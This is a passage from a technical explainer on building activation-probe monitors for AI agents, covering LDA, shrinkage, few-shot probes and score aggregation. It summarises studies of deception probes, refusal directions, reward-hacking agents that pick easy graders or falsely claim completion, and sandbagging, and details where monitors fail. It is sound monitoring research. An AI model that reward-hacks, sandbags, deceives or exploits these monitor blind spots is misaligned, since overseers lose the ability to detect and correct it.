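The distance also separates safe from unsafe steps less well as features accumulate. Suppose the builder adds 98 features that behave the same in both kinds of step. Each adds about 1 to the squared distance of every step, so the average rises from 2 to 100 for safe steps and from 7 to 105 for unsafe ones. The random variation around those averages grows too, and the AUROC falls from 0.86 to about 0.60.

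### From separation to missed cases

| Method | Labelled examples | Weights in the example | Separation | AUROC | Recall at a 1% false alarm rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PCA, mostly safe data | None | (1, 0) | 1.00 | 0.76 | 9% |
| Difference of means | Both classes | (3, 2) | 1.41 | 0.84 | 18% |
| Mahalanobis distance | Safe only | None | Not applicable | 0.86 | 27% |
| LDA, or logistic regression with a weak penalty and plenty of data | Both classes | (0.33, 2) | 2.24 | 0.94 | 46% |

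The last two columns assume that the features follow normal distributions. For a projection, the difference between a random unsafe score and a random safe one has a mean of d' and a variance of 1 + 1 = 2, in units of the score's standard deviation. The AUROC is the chance that this difference is positive, which is Φ(d'/√2), where Φ(t) is the share of a standard normal distribution below t. For LDA, that is Φ(1.58) = 0.94.

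To get a 1% false alarm rate, the builder puts the threshold 2.33 standard deviations above the safe mean. The unsafe mean is d' standard deviations above the safe mean, so recall is Φ(d' − 2.33). For LDA that is Φ(−0.09), or 46%, so the monitor misses more than half of the unsafe steps despite an AUROC of 0.94. The AUROC also understates how much the choice of method affects recall at this threshold. Switching from the difference of means to LDA adds 0.10 to the AUROC but multiplies recall by two and a half.

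### A direction found without labels for harm

PCA can find something useful if the researcher controls what varies in the data, even though it looks hopeless in the example. *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) studied the "Assistant", the helpful character that chat models play by default. The researchers told three open models with 27 to 70 billion parameters to play 275 other roles, from consultant to ghost. Each model answered 240 questions per role under each of five instructions, which gave 1,200 responses per role. A language model judged whether each response was in character, and the researchers averaged the activations of those that were. This gave 377 to 463 averages per model, because a role could have separate averages for full and partial role-play.

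They then ran PCA on the averages. In all three models, the first axis had fantastical characters such as bards and ghosts at one end and evaluators and reviewers at the other. The default Assistant was 3% of the way in from the evaluators' end. On the next nine axes, it was somewhere in the middle.

The averaging probably explains much of this success. In the two-feature example, suppose a builder averages steps in batches of 100, with each batch entirely safe or entirely unsafe and equal numbers of both. The variances within each class shrink from 9 and 1 to 0.09 and 0.01, so the gap between the classes becomes the main source of variation. The first principal axis then lies within one degree of the difference of means, and its separation on single steps is 1.40 instead of 1.00. But this averaging requires knowing which steps belong together, which Lu and colleagues knew because they had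 assigned the roles themselves.

For most of their experiments, they used a difference of means instead of the PCA axis. They subtracted the average of the role-playing vectors from the Assistant's average and named the result the Assistant Axis. This method used labels for role but none for harm. At the middle layer, the Assistant Axis had a cosine similarity above 0.71 with the first principal axis in every model, so the two were less than about 45 degrees apart.

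A test of whether the axis was related to harm used two-turn conversations. In the first turn, the model played a role and answered an innocuous question. In the second, it received a harmful request, such as one for advice on a ransomware attack. There were 2,750 first turns, each paired with 440 harmful requests. The further the first answer was from the Assistant end, the more often the model then gave harmful answers, with a correlation of 0.39 to 0.52. First answers near the Assistant end were very rarely followed by harmful ones.

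So a direction fitted without any labels for harm helped predict later harmful behaviour, but it would make a poor alarm. A correlation of 0.39 to 0.52 accounts for 15–27% of the variation in the rate of harmful answers, and each rate is an average over 440 answers, so a single answer is harder to predict. A model playing an angel is about as far from the Assistant as one playing a demon, but the demon gives more harmful answers. The position on the axis also depends heavily on the user's latest message, whose content predicted 53–77% of the variation in position. Users who talked about their emotional troubles moved the model away from the Assistant end, so an alarm based on position would go off in many harmless conversations.

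The result is also weaker evidence for PCA than for the difference of means, because the correlation with harm comes from the difference of means. In another model, Llama 3.1 70B, the first principal axis did not clearly separate Assistant-like roles from the others. Lu and colleagues therefore recommend the difference of means for repeating the work. None of their models was working as an agent with tools.

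### More features than examples

The two-feature example assumes that the builder knows the means and variances exactly. In practice, a builder might have to estimate them from 200 labelled steps with 4,096 activations each. The estimated scatter matrix S then has nonzero variance in at most 198 independent directions. The variance is zero in the remaining directions, of which there are at least 3,898, so S has no inverse and LDA would have to divide by zero.

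A worse problem is that the direction can fit random labels as perfectly as true ones. For example, three steps might have the features (0, 0), (4, 1) and (−2, 1). If the builder labels only the second step unsafe, the weights (1/6, 1/3) give the scores 0, 1 and 0. If the builder labels only the third unsafe, the weights (−1/6, 2/3) give 0, 0 and 1. Any other labels work as well, because the builder has three numbers to choose (two weights and an offset) and three equations to satisfy. With 4,096 features there are 4,097 numbers to choose, enough to give up to 4,097 steps any scores, unless the steps happen to line up in some special way.

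Statisticians call this data piling, because all examples of a class land on the same score. In *The maximal data piling direction for discrimination*, Ahn and Marron (2010) note that infinitely many directions do this and study the one that puts the two piles furthest apart. On the examples used to fit it, that direction has an AUROC of 1 and infinite separation. In *Double data piling leads to perfect classification*, Chang, Ahn and Jung (2021) point out that new cases don't land on the piles. They regard the piling as a possible sign of overfitting, which means fitting chance features of one set of examples.

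A fitted direction can separate the training examples perfectly by chance even when there are somewhat more examples than features. Thomas Cover proved in 1965 that randomly labeled examples have a 50% chance of being perfectly separable when there are twice as many examples as fitted parameters (the weights plus the offset). For 4,096 features, that is 8,194 examples.

### Shrinkage and other remedies

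Shrinkage adds a constant α to every variance on the diagonal of S before inverting it:

w = (S + αI)⁻¹(m₁ − m₀)

I is the identity matrix, with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. No variance is zero any longer, so the inverse exists, and directions in which the examples barely vary can no longer get enormous weights. Chang and colleagues describe the whole range of results. As α approaches zero, the direction approaches Ahn and Marron's maximal data piling direction if there are more features than examples. As α grows, it approaches the difference of means. In the two-feature example:

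| α | Weights, before rescaling | Separation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 (LDA) | (0.33, 2) | 2.24 |
| 1 | (0.30, 1) | 2.16 |
| 10 | (0.16, 0.18) | 1.65 |
| Very large (difference of means) | (3, 2) | 1.41 |

Shrinkage does only harm in this example because the variances are exact. With 200 steps and 4,096 features, the estimated variances are mostly wrong, and some shrinkage usually helps. The penalty in logistic regression has a similar effect.

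The best α is hard to predict from theory. Chang and colleagues prove that it can be negative. In their idealised setting, the number of examples is fixed, the number of features grows without limit, and a few strong patterns of correlation run through all the features. Under these conditions, one particular negative α separates new cases perfectly. Builders should therefore try several values and compare them on examples they did not use for fitting.

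A more drastic remedy is to set all the covariances in S to zero and keep only the variances. Bickel and Levina (2004), in *Some theory for Fisher's linear discriminant function, `naive Bayes', and some alternatives*, show that a classifier that ignores correlations greatly outperforms LDA under broad conditions when the number of features grows faster than the number of examples. Correlations contain real information, but ignoring them sometimes reduces separation only slightly. In the two-feature example with a correlation of 0.5, the best possible separation is 2.00, and weights that ignore the correlation still reach 1.89. Errors from estimating millions of covariances from 200 steps can easily reduce separation by more than this difference.

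Builders can also use fewer features. Tillman and Mossing kept 1,000 of about 512,000 sparse autoencoder features. Some builders run PCA first, keep the top few components and fit LDA to those. This makes S invertible, but it can discard the signal. In the two-feature example, keeping one component would keep length and lose the better feature.

The builder needs to score each example with a direction fitted without it. The usual way is to divide the examples into, say, five folds, fit the direction on four, score the fifth, and repeat until every fold has been scored. All steps of one run belong in the same fold, because neighbouring steps share so much text that a direction can score well just by picking up wording specific to that run. The builder must also repeat any choice that uses labels, such as which features to keep, within each round of fitting. To check for leaks between folds,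 the builder can shuffle the labels between runs and repeat the procedure. The AUROC should then be close to 0.5, and if it is 0.7, information is leaking.

### When there are only a few unsafe examples

Builders usually have thousands of safe steps and very few unsafe ones. This imbalance is a limited problem for LDA, because the safe steps alone are enough to estimate m₀ and, if both classes vary in the same way, S. Only m₁ has to be estimated from the unsafe steps.

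If m₀ and S are exact and m₁ is the average of k unsafe examples with p features, the separation that LDA achieves is roughly

D²/√(D² + p/k)

where D is the best possible separation. In the two-feature example D² is 5, and a single unsafe step gives about 1.9 out of a possible 2.24. With 98 useless features added, ten unsafe steps give about 1.3. With 4,096 features in total they give only 0.25, which is close to chance. A stronger signal survives much better. If the classes were ten standard deviations apart along the best direction, ten examples and 4,096 features would still give a separation of about 4.4. A handful of examples can thus be enough for something the model represents very clearly, and nearly useless for something subtle.

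Tyagi and Heimersheim (2025) tested this situation on real activations in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*. They trained probes to detect spam emails from Gemma-2-9b's activations and dishonest answers from Llama-3.3-70B's, with spam and dishonesty as the rare, positive class. The dishonesty benchmark first establishes what the model believes and then pressures it to say something else. For each task, they compared probes trained on equal numbers of positives and negatives with probes trained on the same positives and all available negatives, 1,750 for spam and 340 for honesty. For the linear probes, they weighted the examples so that both classes counted equally. With five spam emails and 1,750 normal ones, each spam email counted 350 times as much as a normal one.

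They repeated the training ten times with different random splits and tested on equal numbers of positives and negatives. The table shows how much the extra negatives changed the average results of the best five of their 13 probe types. Changes in recall are in percentage points, measured at a 1% false alarm rate.

| Test | AUROC, 1–10 positives | Recall, 1–10 positives | AUROC, 50–150 positives | Recall, 50–150 positives |
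| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Spam emails | +0.045 | +9.3 | 0.000 | +1.5 |
| Dishonest answers | +0.055 | +3.4 | +0.007 | +4.1 |
| Spam text messages, after training on emails | +0.012 | −3.1 | −0.011 | −5.9 |

Extra negatives helped most when positives were scarcest, and they are easy to collect because safe examples are abundant. But they did not help on text messages, where recall fell, plausibly because the probes learned more about normal emails, which is of little use for text messages. This is a reason to collect an agent monitor's safe steps from the application where it will be used.

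Tyagi and Heimersheim also had a small language model, GPT-4o mini, write additional spam emails based on one to ten real ones. For the five best probes, doubling the number of positives this way worked best, raising AUROC by 0.026 and recall by 10.4 points, about as much as doubling the number of real examples. Averaged over all 13 probe types, tripling worked best. With ten or twenty times as many positives, performance generally got worse, especially when there were very few real emails to start from. They suspect the probes began to learn the style of the generated emails, some of which they found to be very similar to each other. Probes on sparse autoencoder features, however, kept improving even at the highest ratios.

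These tests were easier than monitoring an agent. Spam is a simple concept for a language model, and Tyagi and Heimersheim removed the emails that the model itself misclassified, which probably excluded many of the hard cases. They tested synthetic positives only on spam, which language models can write easily. Realistic examples of an agent quietly exceeding its authority may be much harder to generate, and training a probe on near-copies of three known incidents would do little to help it detect a different one.

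Having few unsafe examples also makes the result hard to check. Tyagi and Heimersheim fixed the penalty strength in advance for their main results, because a builder with only a handful of unsafe examples can't spare any for tuning. A builder with five real ones can leave out each in turn, fit a direction using the other four, and score the one left out. If all five score below most safe steps, the direction is useless. But if the monitor catches four of the five, its true recall could easily be 50% or 95%.

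## What the projection keeps and what it discards

Even if unlimited data let a builder estimate every weight exactly, the projection would still reduce thousands of numbers to one. Depending on the conditions, that number can keep all the information about risk in the features or miss an entire kind of unsafe behaviour.

### A projection cannot add information

Information theory measures in bits how much one quantity reveals about another. If half of all steps are unsafe, finding out whether a given step is unsafe is worth one bit. The mutual information between the features and the label, I(x; label), is how much of that bit someone gains on average by seeing the features. The monitor computes the score z from the features alone, so

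I(z; label) ≤ I(x; label)

This rule, the data processing inequality, applies to any calculation, not just weighted sums. It also applies at each stage of the monitor, so the feature vector can't contain more information about the label than the agent's state does, and the alarm can't contain more than the score.

The two sides are equal when all steps with the same score are equally likely to be unsafe, whatever their features. Statisticians call such a score sufficient.

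The inequality assumes that the builder uses the features as well as possible. A builder with few labelled steps can't do that, so discarding features can still improve a monitor.

### When one number is enough

Suppose the features follow normal distributions with means m₀ for safe steps and m₁ for unsafe ones, and both classes have the same scatter matrix S. The evidence in a step is its log-likelihood ratio, the logarithm of how many times more common its features are among unsafe steps than among safe ones:

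log p₁(x)/p₀(x) = ½(x − m₀)ᵀS⁻¹(x − m₀) − ½(x − m₁)ᵀS⁻¹(x − m₁)

Multiplying out gives ½xᵀS⁻¹x once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. These cancel, which leaves

(m₁ − m₀)ᵀS⁻¹x − ½(m₁ᵀS⁻¹m₁ − m₀ᵀS⁻¹m₀)

The first part is the sum of the features multiplied by their LDA weights, and the second is an offset. By Bayes' rule, adding a constant that depends only on the base rate gives the log-odds that the step is unsafe. The features therefore affect the probability only through the score, which makes the score sufficient. Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson proved in 1933 that an alarm based on this ratio has the highest recall of any rule with the same false alarm rate.

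In the example with length (x₁) and straying from the subject (x₂), the ratio is 0.33x₁ + 2x₂ − 2.5. A text that is 60 words longer than average and exactly on the subject gets −0.5, as does a text of average length that is one point off the subject. If half of all steps are unsafe, each text has a 38% chance of being unsafe, so the projection loses no information about risk by discarding the difference between them.

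### When the classes vary by different amounts

If safe and unsafe steps have different scatter matrices, S₀ and S₁, the squared terms no longer cancel. The ratio then contains

½xᵀ(S₀⁻¹ − S₁⁻¹)x

and no weighted sum of the original features can reproduce this.

Suppose safe and unsafe texts have the same average length, but the standard deviation is 30 words for safe texts and 90 for unsafe ones. This could happen if some attacks make the agent paste whole documents and others make it stop early. Based on length alone, the log of the unsafe-to-safe likelihood ratio is 0.049x₁² − 1.10, where x₁ is the difference from the average length in tens of words. A text 90 words above or below average is therefore about 18 times as common among unsafe steps as among safe ones. A text of exactly average length is three times as common among safe steps.

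A weight on length treats short texts as safe if it is positive and long texts as safe if it is negative, and the AUROC is 0.5 either way. At a 1% false alarm rate, an alarm for long texts catches 22% of the unsafe steps, while an alarm for very long or very short texts catches 39%.

The builder can fix this by adding x₁² to the feature vector, so that a weighted sum works again. Adding every square and product of 4,096 activations would take about 8.4 million more features, so the builder has to choose which ones to add. *Beyond Linear Probes* (2025) extends a linear probe with higher-order terms in stages, so that a monitor can use more computation on difficult inputs.

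### What the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma guarantees

A famous result seems to promise that projections lose little. William Johnson and Joram Lindenstrauss proved in 1984 that a projection can shrink a set of points to far fewer dimensions while nearly preserving all the distances between them. Dasgupta and Gupta (2003), in *An Elementary Proof of a Theorem of Johnson and Lindenstrauss*, give a precise version. For n points and a distortion ε between 0 and 1, some projection to k dimensions, followed by rescaling, changes every squared distance by a factor between 1 − ε and 1 + ε, provided that

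k ≥ 4 ln n / (ε²/2 − ε³/3)

For 1,000 points and a distortion of 20%, k is 1,595 dimensions. That is a large reduction from a million features but a modest one from 4,096 activations. At 10% distortion the bound is about 5,920, more than the original number of activations. The bound is always far above one dimension. Even for two points, with squared distances allowed to change by almost 100%, it is 17.

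The proof uses random directions, and a single random direction makes a very poor risk score. Dasgupta and Gupta note that a vector of length 1, projected from d dimensions onto k random ones, has an expected squared length of k/d. If the class means are five standard deviations apart in 2,048 dimensions, with equal noise in every direction, one random direction gives a root-mean-square separation of 5/√2,048 ≈ 0.11 standard deviations. The table shows the separation with more random directions, assuming the builder finds the best weights for combining them.

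| Directions | Typical separation | Recall at a 1% false alarm rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 random | 0.11 | 1.3% |
| 100 random | 1.10 | 11% |
| 500 random | 2.47 | 56% |
| 1,595 random | 4.41 | 98% |
| 1 fitted, with exact weights | 5.00 | 99.6% |

Rescaling the projected points doesn't help, because it enlarges the noise as much as the gap between the means. The lemma helps judge methods that keep many random mixtures of features, such as feature hashing. A fitted direction instead works because the builder chose it to preserve the gap between two classes, and it can distort every other distance.

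### Two risks that cancel

Different kinds of unsafe behaviour can push a score in opposite directions. An agent that leaks data might write much more than usual, while one that skips its safety checks might write much less. Suppose safe steps have a mean score of 0, leaks have a mean of +3 and skipped checks have a mean of −3, each with a variance of 1. If leaks and skipped checks are equally common, the unsafe steps also have an overall mean of 0, so the difference of class means is zero and a builder using it would conclude that the feature is useless.

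At a 1% false alarm rate, a one-sided alarm goes off when the score is above 2.33. It catches 75% of the leaks but only about one in 20 million skipped checks, because skipped checks lower the score. A two-sided alarm with the same false alarm rate goes off above 2.58 or below −2.58 and catches 66% of each.

Something similar happens in real activations. *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (Kumar, 2026) trained linear probes on four Gemma 3 models with 1 to 27 billion parameters. It used three datasets, each with 1,000 honest and 1,000 deceptive examples. The deceptive examples were false answers to factual questions in the first dataset, deception in role-play in the second, and answers that contradict what the model appears to believe in the third. Every probe had an AUROC of at least 0.98 on the dataset it was trained on, but only 0.147 to 0.874 on the others.

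In the largest model, the probe for false factual answers had an AUROC of 0.147 on the third dataset, which is much worse than chance. It gave the deceptive answer a lower score than the honest one in 85% of pairs. If a builder pooled these two datasets, the examples would pull the weights in opposite directions wherever the probe relied on the same features.

The reversal may come more from the datasets than from deception. They use system prompts, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation, to make the model honest or deceptive. In 29–41% of the supposedly false factual answers, the model answered correctly despite being told to lie, and the probe detected these about as well as real lies. So the probe may have learned to recognise the prompt rather than deception. Either way, a builder faces the same danger, because the average AUROC over all types of risk can hide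 a type for which the score tends to rank safe cases as riskier than dangerous ones.

### Evidence for one direction and for several

Research on refusal, where a model declines a request, popularized the idea of a single safety direction. Arditi and colleagues (2024) computed a direction by subtracting a model's mean activation on harmless prompts from its mean activation on harmful ones. Removing this direction from the activations made the model refuse fewer harmful requests, and adding it made the model refuse harmless ones. They concluded that a single direction mediates refusal.

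Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, used gradient descent instead of a difference of means to search for directions that control refusal. They looked for sets of perpendicular directions that would also control refusal when mixed with any nonnegative weights. These mixtures form a cone. They found cones of up to five dimensions in Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 models, although some directions in the larger cones worked poorly. They also found directions that barely affected each other when removed. Removing four or more of these together from one small model suppressed its refusals more effectively than removing the difference-of-means direction.

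A cone is less of a problem for a monitor than the two cancelling risks, because a direction through its middle points partly towards every edge, but projecting onto that direction would still weaken the signal. If a request moved the activations along only one edge of a five-dimensional cone, and the noise were equal in all directions, the middle direction would keep 1/√5, or 45%, of the separation. A separation of 5 would become 2.24, and recall at a 1% false alarm rate would fall from 99.6% to 46%.

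In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) found evidence for both views. They computed refusal directions for 11 categories, including hate speech, requests for professional advice and questions too incomplete to answer. In Gemma-2-9B, the cosine similarity between two directions was typically 0.4–0.6, and some pairs were almost perpendicular. Each direction came from only 32 prompts of each kind, so sampling noise may account for some of the difference. Yet adding any of the 11 directions had nearly the same effect. As the model refused more harmful requests, it also refused more harmless ones. The directions differed mainly in how they made the model refuse, for example by citing a policy or asking for missing details.

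Although one direction was enough to cause refusals of every kind, several were needed to account for all of them. When Joad and colleagues removed the safety direction, safety refusals fell sharply, but the model still refused roughly 30–50% of the time in categories such as incomplete questions and requests beyond its abilities.

These experiments changed models' behaviour, whereas a monitor only has to detect risk. *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (2026) reports a dissociation between detecting deception and controlling it. *HARC* (2026) uses separate directions for harmfulness and refusal, reading harmfulness at the last token of the user's instruction and refusal at a later token. A monitor that uses the refusal direction can miss a request that the model represents as harmful but answers anyway.

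*Minionese* (2026) found that linear probes could detect harmful requests in all languages except those with the least training data. The probes worked even in some languages where attacks on the model succeeded more often. But the signal was in different parts of activation space for different languages, so a direction fitted on English may not work in others.

Using more directions doesn't always help. *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (2026) fitted ten directions to languages with plenty of training data and tested them on others. On Llama, these raised the score from 0.653 to 0.765 on one benchmark and from 0.560 to 0.713 on another. On Qwen and Gemma, a single direction adjusted with one example from the new language did best.

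Studies of deception disagree partly because "one direction" can mean different things. Kumar trained probes on the leading principal components of the activations. On false factual answers, one component gave an AUROC of 0.61–0.80, and five gave 0.91–0.99. Kumar concludes that the single-direction hypothesis is "decisively rejected", but a linear probe on five components still uses a single direction in the original activations, because each component is itself a weighted sum of activations. The probe on all activations also uses a single direction, and it scored at least 0.998. Kumar's test therefore rules out only the hypothesis that this direction is the axis of greatest variation, and builders had little reason to expect that it would be.

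The transfer results are better evidence against a universal direction for deception, and *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) supports the same conclusion. Its best universal probe improved the AUROC by 0.032 over the baseline, while probes matched to the type of deception improved it by 0.108. The researchers matched the probes after seeing the results, so 0.108 is an upper limit. In their synthetic tests, builders who knew the type in advance could apparently reach that limit.

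More varied training data can help a single direction generalize to new response styles. When Kumar had the models answer in eight styles, including pirate talk, slang and sarcasm, the largest model's probe fell to chance. After Kumar added four of the styles to the training data, the probe's mean AUROC on the other four was 0.983.

One direction is often enough for a narrowly defined risk with varied examples, but the evidence doesn't support expecting one direction to cover every kind of deception, every language or every reason for refusing.

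### The same score in different situations

Even a direction that measures the right thing can give a misleading risk score if the danger depends on the agent's options. Wilhelm and Kao (2026) tested this in *From Reward-Hack Activations to Agentic Risk States*, using agents that write out their reasoning before each action. They studied reward hacking, in which a model gets a high reward without doing the task as intended.

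Wilhelm and Kao ran their main test in a modified version of ALFWorld, a text game with household tasks. They added actions that let the agent cheat, such as choosing an easy grader or claiming to have finished. They fine-tuned the agents' models with adapters, which are small sets of additional weights. They trained the Control adapter on harmless data, the Hack adapter on examples of reward hacking, and three others on mixtures of the two.

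The activation score comes from a linear classifier trained to distinguish Control activations from Hack activations. The activations are first converted to sparse autoencoder features, then reduced with PCA. The classifier gives each token of the agent's reasoning a score between 0 and 1. Its training labels were based on which adapter the model had, not on whether the agent was about to cheat.

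The results for Qwen, the model with the most complete data, were:

| Adapter | Mean activation score | Exploit rate | Bad action rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Control | 0.495 | 0.3% | 42.7% |
| Mix05 | 0.816 | 0.7% | 39.9% |
| Mix10 | 0.283 | 4.9% | 55.5% |
| Mix50 | 0.894 | 45.0% | 77.2% |
| Hack | 0.966 | 1.9% | 60.4% |

Bad actions include exploits, which are explicit acts of cheating, as well as invalid moves and moves that undo progress. The Hack adapter had the highest activation score, but Mix50 cheated more than 20 times as often as Hack did. Mix10 also cheated more often than Hack, although it had the lowest score. The exploit rates probably count each act twice, because they correspond to about 370 exploits, while the data for the prediction test contain 184. Halving all the rates would not change the comparison.

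The other models showed the same mismatch. On Falcon, the Hack adapter had a mean score of 0.999 and never cheated, while the Control adapter had a mean score of 0.075 and sometimes did. On Llama, the Hack adapter raised the mean score from 0.005 to 0.751 without producing any exploits.

Wilhelm and Kao then tried to predict the agent's next action with logistic regression. The activation features summarised the score over the reasoning, for example by its mean and by its trend over the last fifth of the tokens. Entropy features summarised the model's uncertainty about each next token in the same way. Context features included the step number, the previous action, the amount of reasoning allowed and whether a chance to cheat was available. All steps of one run stayed in the same cross-validation fold.

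They measured success mainly by the area under the precision–recall curve, which averages precision over all levels of recall. A random ranking scores the base rate, so the table shows the gain over that rate. The last column shows the share of cases caught by flagging the riskiest 20% of steps.

| Next action | Features | Gain over base rate | AUROC | Caught in top 20% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
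| Bad | Activation | 0.020 | 0.565 | 19.7% |
| Bad | Entropy | 0.102 | 0.601 | 25.7% |
| Bad | Activation, entropy and context | 0.164 | 0.667 | 30.6% |
| Exploit | Activation | 0.109 | 0.769 | 67.9% |
| Exploit | Activation and entropy | 0.131 | 0.744 | 61.4% |
| Exploit | Activation, entropy and context | 0.111 | 0.756 | 60.3% |

For bad actions, flagging by activation alone caught no more than flagging at random. Adding entropy and context helped considerably, though even perfect flagging of the top 20% could catch only 38% of bad actions, because 53% of next actions were bad. For exploits, activation alone had the highest AUROC and caught the most cases, and adding context brought no clear benefit. These results make sense because the classifier was trained on reward hacking, not on poor moves in a household game.

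Much of activation's success at predicting exploits may come from telling adapters apart. Mix50 produced 8% of the steps but about three quarters of the exploits, so flagging every Mix50 step would catch more exploits than flagging 20% of steps by activation. Some evidence suggests that activation also predicts exploits within one adapter. At one setting of the reasoning budget, activation alone predicted Mix50's exploits with an AUROC of 0.834, though this result rests on 39 exploits and is the best of several.

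Wilhelm and Kao also subtracted the reward-hacking direction from the activations while the agents worked. This reduced cheating with some but not all of the mixed adapters, so the direction influenced behaviour. In a second environment, a simulated online shop, they tested only activation and entropy together, with 10 to 60 purchases to predict per model. Those tests provide little evidence about the value of context.

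The study supports treating an activation score as one feature among several. Adding a context feature to a weighted sum shifts the threshold for the other features. Suppose a monitor uses z = 3h + 4c − 6, where h is the activation score and c is 1 if the agent has a chance to cheat and 0 otherwise. With h = 0.9, the risk score is 0.67 when cheating is possible and 0.04 when it isn't. If the activation score is informative only when cheating is possible, its weight should also depend on c, which the builder can arrange by adding the product h × c as a feature.

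### Testing whether another direction helps

A builder can choose how many directions to use by adding them one at a time and checking recall on held-out steps. These steps should include kinds of unsafe behaviour, or applications, that the training data lack. In *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, Yoo and Skapars (2026) show how much the choice can matter. They trained probes on deceptive role-play in Llama-3.1-8B and tested them on other kinds of deception. Probes that used all activations had an AUROC of 0.706 on false reports about insider trading and 0.606 on sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms.

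They then started with no features and repeatedly added whichever of the top 100 principal components most improved the AUROC on labelled examples of the new kind, stopping when no component improved it by more than 0.001. The AUROC reached 0.929 on insider trading reports with about 15 components, and 0.832 on sandbagging with about 14. Taking the same number of components in order of variance did much worse on both. The weights still came only from role-play, but they chose the components using labels from the new kind, so these results are an upper bound for a builder who has no such labels.

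Without those labels, Yoo and Skapars asked a language model to judge from examples which components captured a contrast that would carry over to other situations. The 19 components it rated highest in two rounds raised the AUROC to 0.881 on insider trading reports but only to 0.662 on sandbagging.

All of these probes still produce a single weighted sum. Selecting components can remove misleading features, but an alarm that triggers only on high scores can still miss two risks that cancel in the sum. To catch them, the monitor has to score each direction separately and raise an alarm if any score is too high, because adding the scores would produce another single direction.

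The builder can proceed as follows:

1. Fit one direction, set its threshold at the chosen false alarm rate, and record the held-out recall for each kind of unsafe behaviour.
2. Fit a second direction to separate safe training steps from the unsafe training steps that the first direction misses.
3. Raise both thresholds until the two alarms together have the original false alarm rate.
4. Keep the second direction if held-out recall improves by more than chance would explain, and repeat with a third.
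5. Measure the final recall on cases that played no part in these choices.

Step 3 matters because every direction uses up some of the permitted false alarms. If only one direction detects a risk, with a separation of 3, and all directions equally share a total false alarm rate of 1%, recall for that risk is 75% with one direction, 66% with two and 46% with ten. Confirming a small improvement also takes many unsafe cases. With 100 held-out unsafe cases and a recall of 75%, the standard error is more than four percentage points.

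Directions fitted to known risks can all miss a new one. The builder can therefore add a score for how far a step lies from normal behaviour in the directions the monitor ignores. After rescaling the features so that safe steps vary equally in every direction, with a variance of 1, this distance is

r = √(|x − m₀|² − Σ(bᵢ·(x − m₀))²)

where the bᵢ are the fitted directions, made perpendicular and of length 1. The formula takes the squared distance from the safe mean and subtracts the part that the fitted directions already measure.

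In the example with length and subject, an agent might stop early and produce a text 120 words shorter than average but exactly on the subject. Its LDA score is −6.5, so it looks safer than almost any other text. Its distance r is 3.58, and only about one safe text in 3,000 has a larger distance. The average unsafe text has a distance of 0 because it lies exactly along the fitted direction.

Like the Mahalanobis distance, r works best on a limited number of features. Many unusual steps will be harmless, so the builder can give r only a small share of the permitted false alarms. If the total permitted rate is 1% and the Mahalanobis distance gets 0.2 percentage points of it, recall on the known kind of unsafe text falls from 46% to 43%.

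## Combining step scores into a score for the whole run

A run can contain dozens of steps and many thousands of tokens, so the builder has to decide how to combine the scores into one number. This decision is separate from fitting the direction, and the same step scores can lead to very different alarms depending on how they are combined. The resignation letter appears in one step of an otherwise ordinary run, while a data leak can build up over ten steps that each look harmless.

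Many probes score single tokens, so the builder often has to combine scores twice, first from tokens into a step score and then from steps into a run score. The same rules work for both.

### How false alarms add up

If each safe step has a 1% chance of raising a false alarm and the steps are independent, the probability that a safe run of 50 steps raises no alarm is 0.99⁵⁰ = 0.605, so about 39% of these runs raise at least one. With 200 steps, 87% do.

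Steps in the same run are rarely independent, because they share a task, a user and a growing block of text. If all 50 steps always had the same score, only 1% of safe runs would raise an alarm. If the scores follow a normal distribution and every pair of steps has a correlation of 0.5, about 17% of safe runs would. Both cases average 0.5 false alarms per run, the same as with independent steps, but correlation concentrates the alarms in fewer runs. A builder therefore can't work out the rate per run from the rate per step alone, and has to count alarms on complete safe runs.

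Lowering the false alarm rate per run also lowers recall. If steps are independent, a rate of 1% per run requires about 0.02% per step, which raises the threshold from 2.33 to 3.54 standard deviations above the safe mean. For an unsafe step with a separation of 3, recall drops from 75% to about 30%.

### Mean and maximum

Let S₁ to Sₙ be the scores of the n steps so far. The two simplest rules are

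mean = (S₁ + … + Sₙ)/n

maximum = the largest of S₁, …, Sₙ

The mean suits harm that raises most scores a little, because averaging reduces random variation, while the maximum suits harm confined to one step. The table shows each rule's recall at a false alarm rate of 1% per run, for 50-step runs whose scores are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1.

| Unsafe pattern | Recall with the mean | Recall with the maximum |
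| --- | --- | --- |
| One step raised by 3 | 3% | 30% |
| Five steps in a row raised by 2 | 18% | 28% |
| All 50 steps raised by 0.5 | 89% | 6% |

Neither rule does well on runs with the five-step burst. Averaging the scores of every five consecutive steps and taking the highest average would catch at least 83% of these runs at the same false alarm rate.

Taking the maximum also makes the run's score sensitive to single words. *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (2026) describes probes that raise false alarms in harmless conversations because one striking token dominates the score. It proposes averaging the highest-scoring windows of text, so that several passages have to contribute to an alarm. The paper reports a 35.55% improvement in recall over strong existing probes at a 1% false alarm rate.

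### Attention-weighted average

An attention-weighted average gives each token or step a weight that depends on its content:

score = (a₁S₁ + … + aₙSₙ)/(a₁ + … + aₙ), with aₜ = exp(q·xₜ)

Here xₜ is the feature vector at step t, and q is a second direction, which the builder fits together with the first. q determines how much weight to give each step's score, which is computed using the first direction. This rule suits runs where the harm occurs in a few steps that the features can identify.

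The weighted average becomes less sensitive to a single informative token as the run gets longer. Suppose that token has a weight of 403 and every other token has a weight of 1. It then has 29% of the total weight in a run of 1,000 tokens, but 0.04% in a run of a million.

Probes that read only the last token don't need to combine scores. However, *Before the Last Token* (Doda, 2026) found that they miss many jailbreaks, even though the earlier tokens of those prompts can contain evidence a probe could detect.

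### Exponential moving average

The exponential moving average (EMA) mixes each new score with the previous average:

Eₜ = αSₜ + (1 − α)Eₜ₋₁, starting from E₀ = 0

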